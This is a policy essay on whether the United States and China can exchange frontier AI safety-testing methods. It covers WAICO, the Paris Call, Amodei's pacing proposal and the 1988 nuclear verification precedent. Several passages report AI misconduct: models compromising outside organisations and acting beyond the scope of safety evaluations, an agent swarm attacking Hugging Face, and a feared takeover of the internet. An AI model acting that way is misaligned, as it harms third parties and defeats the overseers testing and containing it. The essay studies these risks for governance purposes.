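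The Global AI Governance Action Plan followed in July 2025. Its text, given in Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), describes AI as an "international public good". The plan again called for a system to test and evaluate AI risks, and for countries to share information about threats. It did not name an institution that would run the tests or set the score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release.

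At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), with Shanghai as its likely home, according to Fudan University. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Three days later, Guo said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify. He also spoke of bringing the organisation into actual operation, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language service, so in late 2026 WAICO existed in law but was still being set up.

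WAICO looks like a poor place for the United States and China to compare tests. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) listed 37 members in August, including Russia, Brazil, Indonesia and South Africa but no G7 member. Frontier testing is not among WAICO's three priorities, which SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China, gives as training and other capacity building, matching suppliers of AI with countries that need it, and supporting the UN. Guo, too, said the work would focus on developing countries.

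WAICO could still influence standards. Many members have little AI industry of their own, and a country that gets its models, training and technical advice from China may adopt Chinese test methods too. SESEC leaves open whether WAICO will produce real pluralism or spread Chinese-led standards. The second outcome would be awkward for Beijing's argument, since a standard written mainly in Shanghai would have the same defect as one written mainly in Washington. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China considers the offer to developing countries more attractive than most of China's earlier efforts of this kind, but she wants to see a broader range of countries join before she believes it is gaining support.

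The organisation is also outside the UN system, as Caixin Global's *China launches Shanghai-based AI governance body with 29 founding nations* (2026) notes, although China calls the UN the main channel. Secretary-General António Guterres did not seem to object, since he attended the signing and described WAICO as a "natural development" of the 2023 initiative.

Within the UN, China has concentrated on access to AI. It sponsored a resolution on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, which the General Assembly adopted by consensus in 2024 with American support. At the first session of the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026, China's ambassador, Jia Guide, spoke about capacity building and closing the divide between countries, according to Chen's account. Most governments take these concerns seriously. But the dialogue cannot bind anyone, and the UN has no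 laboratory for testing frontier models, so any practical work on tests would have to happen somewhere else.

### State media and scholars

State-media commentary is usually harsher than the ministry and sometimes more ambitious. On 18 September, a Global Times editorial, *GT Voice* (2026), accused leading American companies of using AI risk to keep competitors out, and "certain forces in Washington" of using a supposed Chinese threat as a pretext for chip controls. It then called for bringing both powers under "one common safety framework". The editorial repeats Guo's statement of 14 September, but that statement contained neither the charge about chips nor the proposal for a common framework. Global Times belongs to the Communist Party's newspaper group and rarely strays far from official thinking, but its editorials do not commit the government.

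Scholars have made more practical proposals. Before the September summit, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University suggested that the two governments name the departments responsible for AI risks, decide which incidents require a warning, and hold regular talks between officials and technical experts. His colleague Zhou Bo wanted a crisis channel with clear conditions for using it and, if possible, common rules. China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) reports both proposals. Sun separated chips and export controls from shared dangers such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, which suggests that he thinks the two governments can work on those dangers while they fight over chips and export controls.

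The most developed proposal on testing came from the commentator Zhang Yue on 2 November, in Yicai Global's *Fiercer China-US AI Rivalry Calls for Closer Cooperation* (2026). Zhang would keep strict limits on military AI, advanced chip design and tools for attacking critical infrastructure, and cooperate on much of the rest, including mutual recognition of technical standards such as those for safety testing. The reasoning is largely commercial, because having to pass different tests to sell in China and in the United States raises a company's costs.

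Mutual recognition would go far beyond what Bessent has described, and it assumes more trust than exists. Zhang is not a government negotiator, but the article is evidence that people in China can publicly argue for shared testing without first demanding an end to chip controls.

### Chinese calls for stronger safety work

Chinese scientists were pressing for limits on AI well before Xi took up the subject in July. In March 2024, Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner at Tsinghua, and other Chinese researchers met Western colleagues in Beijing and signed a statement of red lines. One was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Thorbecke reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Zhipu, said more recently that self-improving AI would require international cooperation to keep the whole world safe. Thorbecke also reports that Wang Ruomeng,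 an official at China's main economic planning agency, has said that no single country can deal with AI safety alone.

Developers published a safety report with only about 31 of 857 model releases (3.6%) between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to an analysis that Thorbecke cites in her discussion of Chinese companies.

This has begun to change. Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model, including outside evaluations of severe risks, which Thorbecke calls a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek had outside evaluators examine whether people could lose control of its V4 Pro model. Moonshot made its newest model weaker at hacking, and Alibaba kept the stronger version of its latest flagship model closed. Thorbecke doubts the trend will be enough but thinks it is real, partly because the Communist Party has its own reasons to fear machines it cannot control.

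Alibaba's decision also affects the bargaining. If more Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed, perhaps for good safety reasons, Washington will have to ask for access to those models instead of downloading them as it did before.

Outside specialists disagree about how much the views of China's leaders have changed. Arcesati considers the July speech Xi's first known reference specifically to loss of control over AI, but finds it unclear whether China's leaders share the international safety community's worries about models with flawed goals. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also in the DigiChina collection, offers the simpler explanation that officials could treat the dangers of frontier AI as remote while Chinese models lagged, but now cannot. Lu leaves open whether the shift is "strategic or opportunistic".

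### Does the demand for equality delay testing?

Critics can argue that Beijing could always say its condition of equality has not been met, because equality might mean an equal voice in writing standards, equal access to chips, or political respect in general. Xi also wants a global framework based on consensus, which could take many years to reach among more than 190 UN members. Meanwhile, Chinese companies would keep catching up, and China could negotiate later from a stronger position. China took a similar position on nuclear arms control in 2020, when its officials declined to join talks with the United States and Russia on the ground that both had far larger arsenals.

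Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, also doubts Beijing's sincerity. She argues that China's claim to belong to the developing world is becoming less convincing, and that Beijing would probably put its political preferences before its promises of equality and diversity. For example, she finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's effort to build a language model on its own data to reduce its dependence on Chinese models.

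The best evidence against the charge that China is stalling is what it did in September. It agreed to the dialogue and the incident channel while American chip controls were still in force and the UN had settled nothing. A government that wanted only to stall could have told Washington to take the matter to the UN in Geneva. Neither side has publicly explained why the November round did not take place, so its absence is not good evidence of Chinese stalling either. The United States has also rejected global rules altogether, so China can hardly be the only obstacle to common standards.

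The objection is therefore fairly strong when applied to binding standards but weak when applied to an exchange of methods, where equality is easy to arrange because each side can give one briefing and receive one. If Washington offers such an exchange and Chinese officials reply that they must first have more chips, the critics will have a good case. If Chinese officials instead send people who run tests, the talk of equal standing will have caused very little delay.

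## Outside governments, researchers and critics: for and against testing with a rival

Outside the two governments, some people combine hawkish and dovish views. Some supporters of talks with China want them partly to gather intelligence, and some of the people most worried about AI also want to keep China behind. Researchers and critics disagree about whether to start with an exchange of testing methods, press for limits on development, or keep China out of American testing altogether.

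### Start with a narrow exchange

Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, argued in July that talks were in the United States' own interest. Talking is "how we get visibility into where China is going", she told an Asia Society audience in San Francisco, as Chow reported. She asked whether Washington wanted to lose its chance to understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

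This argument should appeal to Americans who distrust China, but Chinese officials can also read it. If former American officials describe talks as a way to find weaknesses, Beijing has a good reason to send diplomats with prepared statements instead of engineers. China would also learn about the United States in the same meetings.

Others argue for cooperation without trying to outwit the other side. In ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University says a formal agreement may be nearly impossible but the US and Chinese presidents did not need one. In Sacks's view, they only had to acknowledge that AI endangers both countries, which would give officials the political space to do more. Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a defence conference in Beijing the same week that the two countries should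 build up their dialogue on AI because the need for cooperation was growing.

Dylan Welch, in the German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety*, expected little from the September summit and admitted that recent talks between the two countries had produced mostly frustration. He still wanted them to build channels before they needed them. His best evidence is this summer's accidents: Anthropic found that its models had compromised three outside organisations in July, and both Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 acted outside the intended scope of safety evaluations.

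Welch's list suggests that advice on how to isolate a test computer from the internet would be a good first topic for an exchange. Several of the accidents on the list happened during tests, because the testers had not sealed off the model's surroundings properly. Such advice would help both countries and reveal very little about how capable anyone's model is. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, also favours exchanging information that is not sensitive.

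Supporters of this approach often cite the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, but the scientists want considerably more. The second meeting produced the Beijing statement of red lines in March 2024. At the third, in Venice that September, participants including Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio called for developers to make a strong case that a model is safe before deploying it, once its abilities pass an agreed threshold. They also wanted research into ways for states to check each other's safety claims. They see exchanging methods as preparation for binding rules and would be disappointed if the exchange went no further.

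### Limit development

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argued in September that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly (Amodei, 2026).

Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about this summer because it increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, and its progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the July attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. The attack did little damage, but he thinks a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over the internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers, and that such a swarm might exist within 6 to 12 months.

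He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to show the behaviour that researchers needed to study. Today's models do show it, so an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. By pacing he means that companies would take enough time to make their models safe and outsiders would confirm that they had, not that training would halt.

His plan has three steps. First, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, as some bank regulators already have. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training process as well as its finished products. Anthropic committed to this step on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government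 help where the law hinders them. Third, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as they could verify compliance.

Embedding evaluators in companies would go well beyond the pre-release tests that governments run now. The evaluators could notice a company secretly speeding up, which an exchange of testing methods could not do. But applying the same check to a global agreement would amount to inspection, since people Washington trusts would work inside Chinese laboratories and people Beijing trusts would work inside American ones.

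Amodei's position on China makes this harder. He wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China", but he also wanted the United States to slow China's progress and keep its restrictions on advanced chips, according to ABC News. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Guardian, quotes his goal of keeping democracies' lead over autocracies "as large as possible". China's foreign ministry responded with its warning about fear-mongering. Lian Jye Su of the research group Omdia said China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies after spending years narrowing the gap. But Gabriel Wagner, who researches Chinese AI safety policy, saw more common ground than people might assume, since China's updated safety framework also covers autonomous agents and AI that improves itself. It seems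 China might discuss the dangers Amodei describes but would refuse his terms.

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) argue that China will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "throttling" to bring about a deal that binds both sides. This is more realistic than hoping Beijing will accept second place out of prudence, but it is risky because the threat can look exactly like an attempt to hold China back for good.

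The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, thinks the United States should first find out what Beijing wants. On 8 September Bessent said that the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". The think tank argued that nobody knew how either government would respond to a call for pacing, and that the administration was obliged to attempt a serious dialogue on it. This seems right, since Washington would lose very little by asking and would learn something even from a refusal.

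Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) set out principles for legislation and some voluntary steps by Anthropic, including a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project modelled this delay in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If that estimate is even roughly right, one company can do very little alone, which supports Amodei's claim that pacing needs coordination.

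Supporters of a treaty would go further. The campaign group PauseAI wants an international pause that China would also have to sign, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched during the UN General Assembly in September 2025, is an appeal for a political agreement on a few things AI must never do or be used for. It has more than 300 prominent supporters, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award. Its *Individual Signatories* page includes the head of PauseAI US and Zhipu's Tang Jie, so the idea has at least some support in China's industry. The organisers wanted an agreement by the end of 2026, but with less than four weeks left, they will almost certainly miss that date.

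These two kinds of agreement would need very different amounts of testing. A red line against AI that copies itself without permission is useless unless someone can test whether a model does so and both sides accept the result. Some treaty supporters would instead cap the computing power that developers may use for training, and verify the cap by tracking AI chips. Inspectors could then count chips without running the model, which rivals might accept more easily. But computing power is only a rough guide to danger, particularly as AI finds more efficient ways to train AI.

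### Keep China out of American testing

Members of Congress made much of the case against technical cooperation with China in earlier disputes. The most relevant began in February 1996, when a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite built by the American company Loral crashed just after launch. Insurers demanded an independent review. Engineers from Loral and another American company, Hughes, took part, and Loral gave the findings to the Chinese side without the licence it needed. In 1999 a House select committee chaired by the Republican Christopher Cox concluded that the findings had helped China identify the real fault and make its rockets more reliable, which was useful for missiles as well as satellites. Stanford scholars disputed parts of the committee's report, but its basic point that an accident review can help a rival improve its missiles is hard to dismiss.

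The same thing could happen with AI. An agent that ignores a stranger's hidden instructions is safer for its user, but also more useful to an army or an intelligence service. If American testers explain how they find agents that follow such instructions, Chinese developers can use the explanation to fix their own. Supporters of an exchange would presumably welcome that for civilian models, but they need an answer to the concern about military ones.

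In June 2023 Mike Gallagher, who then chaired the House select committee on China, and nine other Republicans urged the State Department not to renew the 1979 US-China science and technology agreement. They argued that China used research ties to strengthen its armed forces. Their examples included a 2018 joint weather project that launched balloons carrying instruments. The Biden administration renewed the agreement in December 2024 but limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. An exchange on frontier AI would therefore probably need separate approval, and Gallagher's successors could raise the same objections.

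A joint test could also give Chinese models credibility they had not earned. The two sides would have to agree on what to measure, and Beijing would be unlikely to accept a test of whether a model repeats Communist Party propaganda. CAISI measured this when it tested DeepSeek on its own. A Chinese company could then advertise a good joint result abroad, and most customers would not notice what the testers had left out.

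Opponents of agreements with China also fear that only the honest side would comply. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its own programme, and the convention had no inspectors to discover it. This precedent is a strong argument against an unverified promise to slow down, but a weak one against an exchange of methods, which restrains nobody. It is also a weak argument against mandatory testing if the tests are cheap. Astral Codex Ten argues that safety rules would reduce the United States' lead only slightly, and guesses that outside safety audits and location checks for chips would cost perhaps another 1% on top of the bills it discusses.

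The fear of intelligence collection is better founded, as Chu's remarks show. Chinese experts in a technical meeting would note which questions the Americans asked and which they avoided, but American experts would do the same, and officials can limit what their side shares. Officials have much less control over a joint test of an unreleased model, where the result may be secret. The opponents seem to have a good case against testing closed American models with China at present, but a fairly weak one against a cautious exchange of methods.

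### The Paris Call

Other governments have mostly tried to build common rules without waiting for the United States and China. Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 participants, many by video, at the Élysée Palace on 9 November. The French presidency published the resulting declaration, the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which calls rigorous evaluation standards an "absolute necessity".

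Accounts differ on who signed the Paris Declaration. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Mistral. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists six countries, omitting Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. The Dutch list is probably more reliable because it comes from a government that signed. Bessent took part in the discussions, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

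The signatories want a common framework for evaluating frontier models, focused particularly on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. They agreed to publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and to create a public repository that could hold red-teaming protocols, benchmarking tools and stress-test results. They also give a role to the existing international network of government testing institutes, whose ten founding members in 2024 included the United States but not China.

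The developers promised less, agreeing to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and consistently with "existing practices and arrangements". A company could meet that commitment without changing what it does. They made a firmer promise to have working ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use, where several of this year's accidents happened. The signatories saw value in agreeing how to classify incidents and in sharing timely warnings, but promised only to explore whether a new mechanism for this would help.

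The declaration sets no common limit on risk, so two signatories could run the same test, get the same score and reach opposite decisions about release. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth, according to Stanciuc. The declaration's public repository may prove to be its most useful part for relations with China. Chinese laboratories could download the same protocols as everyone else, and might start using similar tests without negotiation between Washington and Beijing. But contributors would have to leave out anything they did not want China to read.

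China is willing to sign statements that ask much less of AI developers than an outside evaluation does. In February 2025, it was one of 58 signatories of a statement calling for open, inclusive and ethical AI at an earlier AI summit in Paris, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). The United States and Britain did not sign.

### Britain's compact and the UN's deadline

Britain wants an agreement that would include both rivals. In September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, presented Britain as an honest broker and said it would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a global deal on AI (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026). On 30 November he named the proposal the Manchester Compact. It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks (EconoTimes, *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center*,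 2026). Burnham argued that safeguards were urgent because the risks were nearing a "tipping point" (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*, 2026).

The compact has no signatories yet, and it is unclear who would carry out the independent checks, which models they would cover and what would happen after a bad result. Leaders would be expected to settle these questions by their summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, the dates given in the Cabinet Office's *Manchester to host world leaders at the 2027 G20 Summit* (2026).

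The G20's great advantage is that the United States and China both belong to it, but it works by consensus, and Washington has already asked it not to govern AI. Britain has one of the most experienced government testing bodies in the world, so it could offer technical help as well as host talks. But Beijing may well doubt that Britain, one of America's closest intelligence partners, would be impartial. Britain also plans to seek international agreement before introducing its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), so it would be asking other countries for safety checks that it does not yet require at home.

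The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, set a similar deadline on 23 November, when he called for countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). No countries signed his appeal. Independent oversight might include testing, but the UN would have to borrow laboratories and testers from its members. China will probably welcome a UN framework, since it wants the UN to be the main channel for AI rules. The United States almost certainly will not, after Trump attacked "globalist" control of AI at the General Assembly in September. Without the United States, the framework's largest gap would be the strongest closed models, because the country builds most of them and they are the most difficult for outsiders to test.

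### The facts in dispute

This argument is partly about values, such as how much risk is worth accepting to stay ahead of an authoritarian state, but much of it depends on facts that people could investigate.

The case for testing with a rival depends partly on how much the rival would learn that it could not find in published work, and partly on what a lead of a few months is worth. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees with Amodei that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities count as a lead and how a slightly better model turns into military domination. Manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. Even a short delay for testing could be dangerous if a small lead is decisive, but otherwise Washington can be much more patient.

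Nobody knows whether China would accept limits that did not lock in an American lead, or whether outsiders could detect a secret training run. Bessent and Su have given opinions about Beijing's intentions, but neither could cite a Chinese response to a concrete offer. Friendly countries could try chip tracking and embedded evaluators among themselves before anyone relied on them with a rival.

Timing may be the most important of these questions. If Amodei is right that a swarm able to seize the internet could exist between March and September 2027, agreements reached in Manchester that November would come too late, and the two governments would have to start with whatever tests they already have. If his estimate is several years too early, they can begin with briefings and gradually find out whether they trust each other's results.

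## Must chip controls and political disputes be settled first?

The United States and China probably do not have to settle their disputes before they exchange testing methods, but one of these disputes could easily end the exchange. They were already quarrelling over chips, Taiwan and model theft when they agreed to talk about AI risks, and they still are. The chip dispute has not stopped the AI talks so far, although China has broken off other security talks over Taiwan.

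### The conditions each side has set

The clearest condition came from Yuyuan Tantian, the commentary account with ties to CCTV. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that a post on 30 August demanded proof, before any "substantive" talks, that American AI companies were under the same safety, disclosure and audit rules. The post also called for all participants to decide together what counts as a genuine security threat. Chinese officials often use the account to signal their thinking, but it does not speak formally for the government. He Lifeng met Bessent three weeks later, although Washington had offered no such proof. Either the demand was a starting position for negotiation, or Beijing did not regard the September talks as substantive.

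The claim that Beijing wants chip controls lifted first is mostly an inference by analysts. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue, which is not quite a precondition. On 1 June, the Communist Party's newspaper, People's Daily, attacked American curbs on chips, cloud computing and investment, but the same commentary called AI a "new frontier" for cooperation with the United States, as Tian (2026) reported in *World does not want ‘AI Iron Curtain’, China’s Communist Party mouthpiece says*.

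China has also hesitated to buy the chips it could get. Washington had reportedly approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each, but Nvidia had not delivered any by the time Fudan University published its analysis in late May. American rules required the chips to pass through the United States for testing, which made the Chinese side worry about tampering and back doors. Testing does not automatically create trust, and in this case a test that one side ran alone reduced it.

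Washington has also set a limit: the September talks excluded export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, according to Greer, the US trade representative (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The United States has also accused Chinese companies of copying its models, most formally on 8 September, but it met He twelve days later without publicly requiring the companies to stop. Beijing has made Taiwan a condition for nuclear talks but, as far as the public record shows, not for AI talks.

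Analysts disagree about whether the two governments need to trust each other first. In *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026), the consultant George Chen says that "substance will come only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University argues, in effect, that an alert system needs only an admission that both countries are vulnerable. Both may be right, since Chen was thinking partly of harder subjects, such as AI weapons and distillation. An exchange of testing methods seems closer to the alert system, because each side can decide what to tell the other.

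Other Chinese scholars have asked for something similar. Before the May summit, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua called a sweeping framework unrealistic but proposed technical exchanges on AI safety evaluation, according to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. This is very close to what Bessent said he expected six months later. Cai Cuihong of Fudan wanted reciprocal exchanges on evaluation methods and red-teaming, as long as Washington did not define the framework alone. In the newsletter's summary, neither scholar makes ending chip controls a condition for these exchanges.

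### The talks continued as the chip dispute got worse

Both governments tightened their controls this autumn. On 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, even as it made progress with the United States on the AI dialogue and the incident channel, according to PBS News' *China says it will curb tech exports, including AI* (2026).

A month later, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department announced that data centres anywhere would need an American licence to provide large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. Exporters would also need licences to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, which the department considered likely smuggling routes. Commerce said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule, according to Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads*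 (2026). Bessent's department was therefore drafting chip curbs while he led the AI talks.

Beijing condemned the rule the next day and threatened countermeasures, as *China-US tech tensions flare ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reports. But it did not cancel the summit. On 18 November, Xi urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI, according to Stan's *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) notes that Xi also went to the airport to greet Trump, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. The next day, the two presidents reportedly agreed on the unspecified "minimum guardrails".

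This is good evidence that a chip dispute need not stop the leaders from talking about AI safety. It is weaker evidence about testing, because a friendly meeting and a vague phrase require little of either side. The working round due in November apparently did not take place. The new rule may have contributed, but no official has said so, and when the rule came out, half the month had already passed without an announced date.

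Export controls could also obstruct testing directly. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's proposal covers the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through an API, which lets outsiders use a model on its owner's computers. If Beijing adopts the proposal in this form, an American institute could presumably still send test questions to a closed Chinese model, but it might need a Chinese licence to install a copy on its own machines. The two governments could keep their controls, but they would need to make exceptions for testers.

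### The talks Beijing broke off

China has let a political dispute stop security talks before. American and Chinese officials discussed nuclear arms control on 6 November 2023, and Washington wanted a second round. On 17 July 2024, China's foreign ministry announced that it was holding off on further talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. In June alone, these included $300 million in fighter-jet parts and $360 million in drones and loitering munitions, according to *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales* (Liang, 2024). The ministry's spokesperson, Lin Jian, said talks could continue only if the United States respected China's "core interests".

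China had gone further in August 2022, when it cancelled several military channels and suspended climate talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. The climate talks resumed within months, but China did not agree to restore the military channels until the Woodside summit in November 2023. This precedent is discouraging for the new incident channel, because the two countries would most need to tell an AI accident from an attack during a crisis over Taiwan.

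The Geneva talks on AI in May 2024 were not soon followed by a second round either, but the delay is harder to blame on a particular dispute. Chinese officials complained in Geneva about technology restrictions, and the Biden administration's term then ended before a second round took place. Fudan University reports that the second round never reached the agenda after Trump returned to office in 2025. The change of government explains the delay at least as well as the chip controls do, since those controls were still in place when the two sides agreed to resume talks in May 2026.

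The dispute over Taiwan did not stop all cooperation between China and the United States in 2024. Xi and Biden reached their Lima agreement on human control of nuclear weapons four months after China suspended arms-control talks, and weeks after Washington approved another arms package for Taiwan worth about $2 billion. Leaders can endorse a principle in one meeting, but arms-control talks and AI safety testing both require officials to meet repeatedly, which makes testing more vulnerable to political disputes than the summits suggest.

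### The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988

The closest historical precedent is an experiment in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. They did it to rescue the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev had signed on 3 July 1974. The treaty limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Both countries said they were observing it, but the US Senate had not approved it, partly because some senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet tests accurately enough.

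The United States estimated the yield, or power, of Soviet nuclear explosions from seismic waves recorded at its stations outside the Soviet Union. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) gives the formula as M = A + B log q plus a correction for local rock, where M is the strength of the signal, q is the yield, and A and B are constants from past tests. Most of those tests took place in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the waves. The rock under the main Soviet site in Kazakhstan weakens them much less, so a Soviet explosion looked bigger than an American one of the same size.

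American scientists had known about this since at least 1965, when the Nevada formula gave 300 kilotons for an 80-kiloton test in Alaska. In 1977 an Air Force panel agreed to a correction but cautiously recommended only about half of what the data suggested. For most of the 1980s, the US government accused Moscow of "likely" violations, which van der Vink and Paine attribute to the inadequate correction.

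Ronald Reagan wanted to measure Soviet nuclear tests on site with an American method called CORRTEX. Workers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens shows how powerful the explosion was. Moscow had not agreed to the routine use of CORRTEX.

In 1987 specialists from both countries' weapons laboratories joined the diplomats in Geneva, and that December the two governments agreed to try out the methods together. Specialists visited each other's test sites in January 1988, and the foreign ministers signed a detailed agreement in Moscow at the end of May. On 17 August Soviet and American scientists measured an explosion set off by the United States in Nevada. On 14 September they measured another at the Soviet site near Semipalatinsk, in Kazakhstan.

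The Nevada result embarrassed the Americans, who had to ask for the same allowance for measurement error that they had been reluctant to give the Soviet Union. CORRTEX reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the treaty limit, while the Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismic stations had measured 140. This did not mean the United States had cheated, because CORRTEX had an uncertainty of about 30% and a 140-kiloton explosion could easily have produced a reading of 160.

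The experiment helped negotiators finish new verification rules, and the Senate unanimously approved the treaty on 25 September 1990. The US government still refused to release the yield of the Soviet explosion, even though Moscow had given permission, according to van der Vink and Paine.

### Why it worked in 1988

Washington and Moscow had not settled their other disputes. Soviet troops were still leaving Afghanistan, and Western governments still restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet Union. But relations were improving quickly, and the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* credits the experiment to the thaw that followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985. The experiment might well have been impossible five years earlier.

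Export controls had stopped a smaller project. In 1979 the United States proposed putting an American seismic station in the Russian city of Obninsk, and the Soviet Union accepted a few months later. By then Moscow had sent troops into Afghanistan, and Washington decided that its new technology controls did not allow it to supply the equipment. In 1988 the two governments arranged to fly in what the scientists needed.

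Private scientists also acted before their governments did. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three seismic stations around the nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. Universities could do something similar now by testing the same open-weight AI model in both countries and comparing the results.

The participants recalled that trust grew out of the work. Evgeny Avrorin, a Soviet weapons scientist, said both sides built it step by step. His account supports Sun's view that trust need not come first, though people who took part in a famous success may remember it too fondly.

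van der Vink and Paine offer a less flattering explanation. The Reagan administration opposed further limits on nuclear testing, and CORRTEX could not threaten its test programme. It requires a hole next to the bomb, so it cannot detect a secret test and would be little use for enforcing a complete ban. In their view, the long argument over measurement helped opponents delay such a ban. On the day of the Nevada explosion, the White House said the United States "must continue to test", in a statement published by the Reagan Library (1988). Supporters of limits on AI should therefore worry about more than whether the two countries start exchanging testing methods. The exchange could go well and still become an excuse for putting off anything stricter.

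### Where the comparison with AI fails

The biggest difference is that the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed on a limit, so their scientists in 1988 had to work out whether an explosion was above or below 150 kilotons. The United States and China have not agreed, for example, on a level of hacking ability at which a company must hold back a model. Their testers would have to help decide what to measure before they could debate how accurate the measurements were.

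Yield is also a physical quantity that doesn't depend on the skill of the scientist measuring it, whereas a hijacking score can rise sharply when better red-teamers write the attacks. A large nuclear explosion sends waves around the world even if the country that set it off wants to keep it secret, but a company can train and use a dangerous model internally without producing any comparable signal.

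Finally, the American and Soviet governments controlled their bombs and test sites, whereas companies own nearly all frontier models. An American official might therefore promise access to a model that the government could not legally provide. A joint test of an open-weight model would avoid the ownership problem, but it would be a much easier experiment than the one in 1988.

### Does China have to catch up first?

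The nuclear treaty also avoided leaving either country clearly behind, a problem that AI negotiators cannot ignore. American officials had considered limits of 75 and 100 kilotons before settling on 150, which did little harm to their weapons programme. The limit also dealt with a possible Soviet advantage in very large tests, which the United States could no longer carry out in Nevada because they damaged buildings in Las Vegas. Because the treaty took effect only in 1976, both countries had almost two years to test bigger warheads first.

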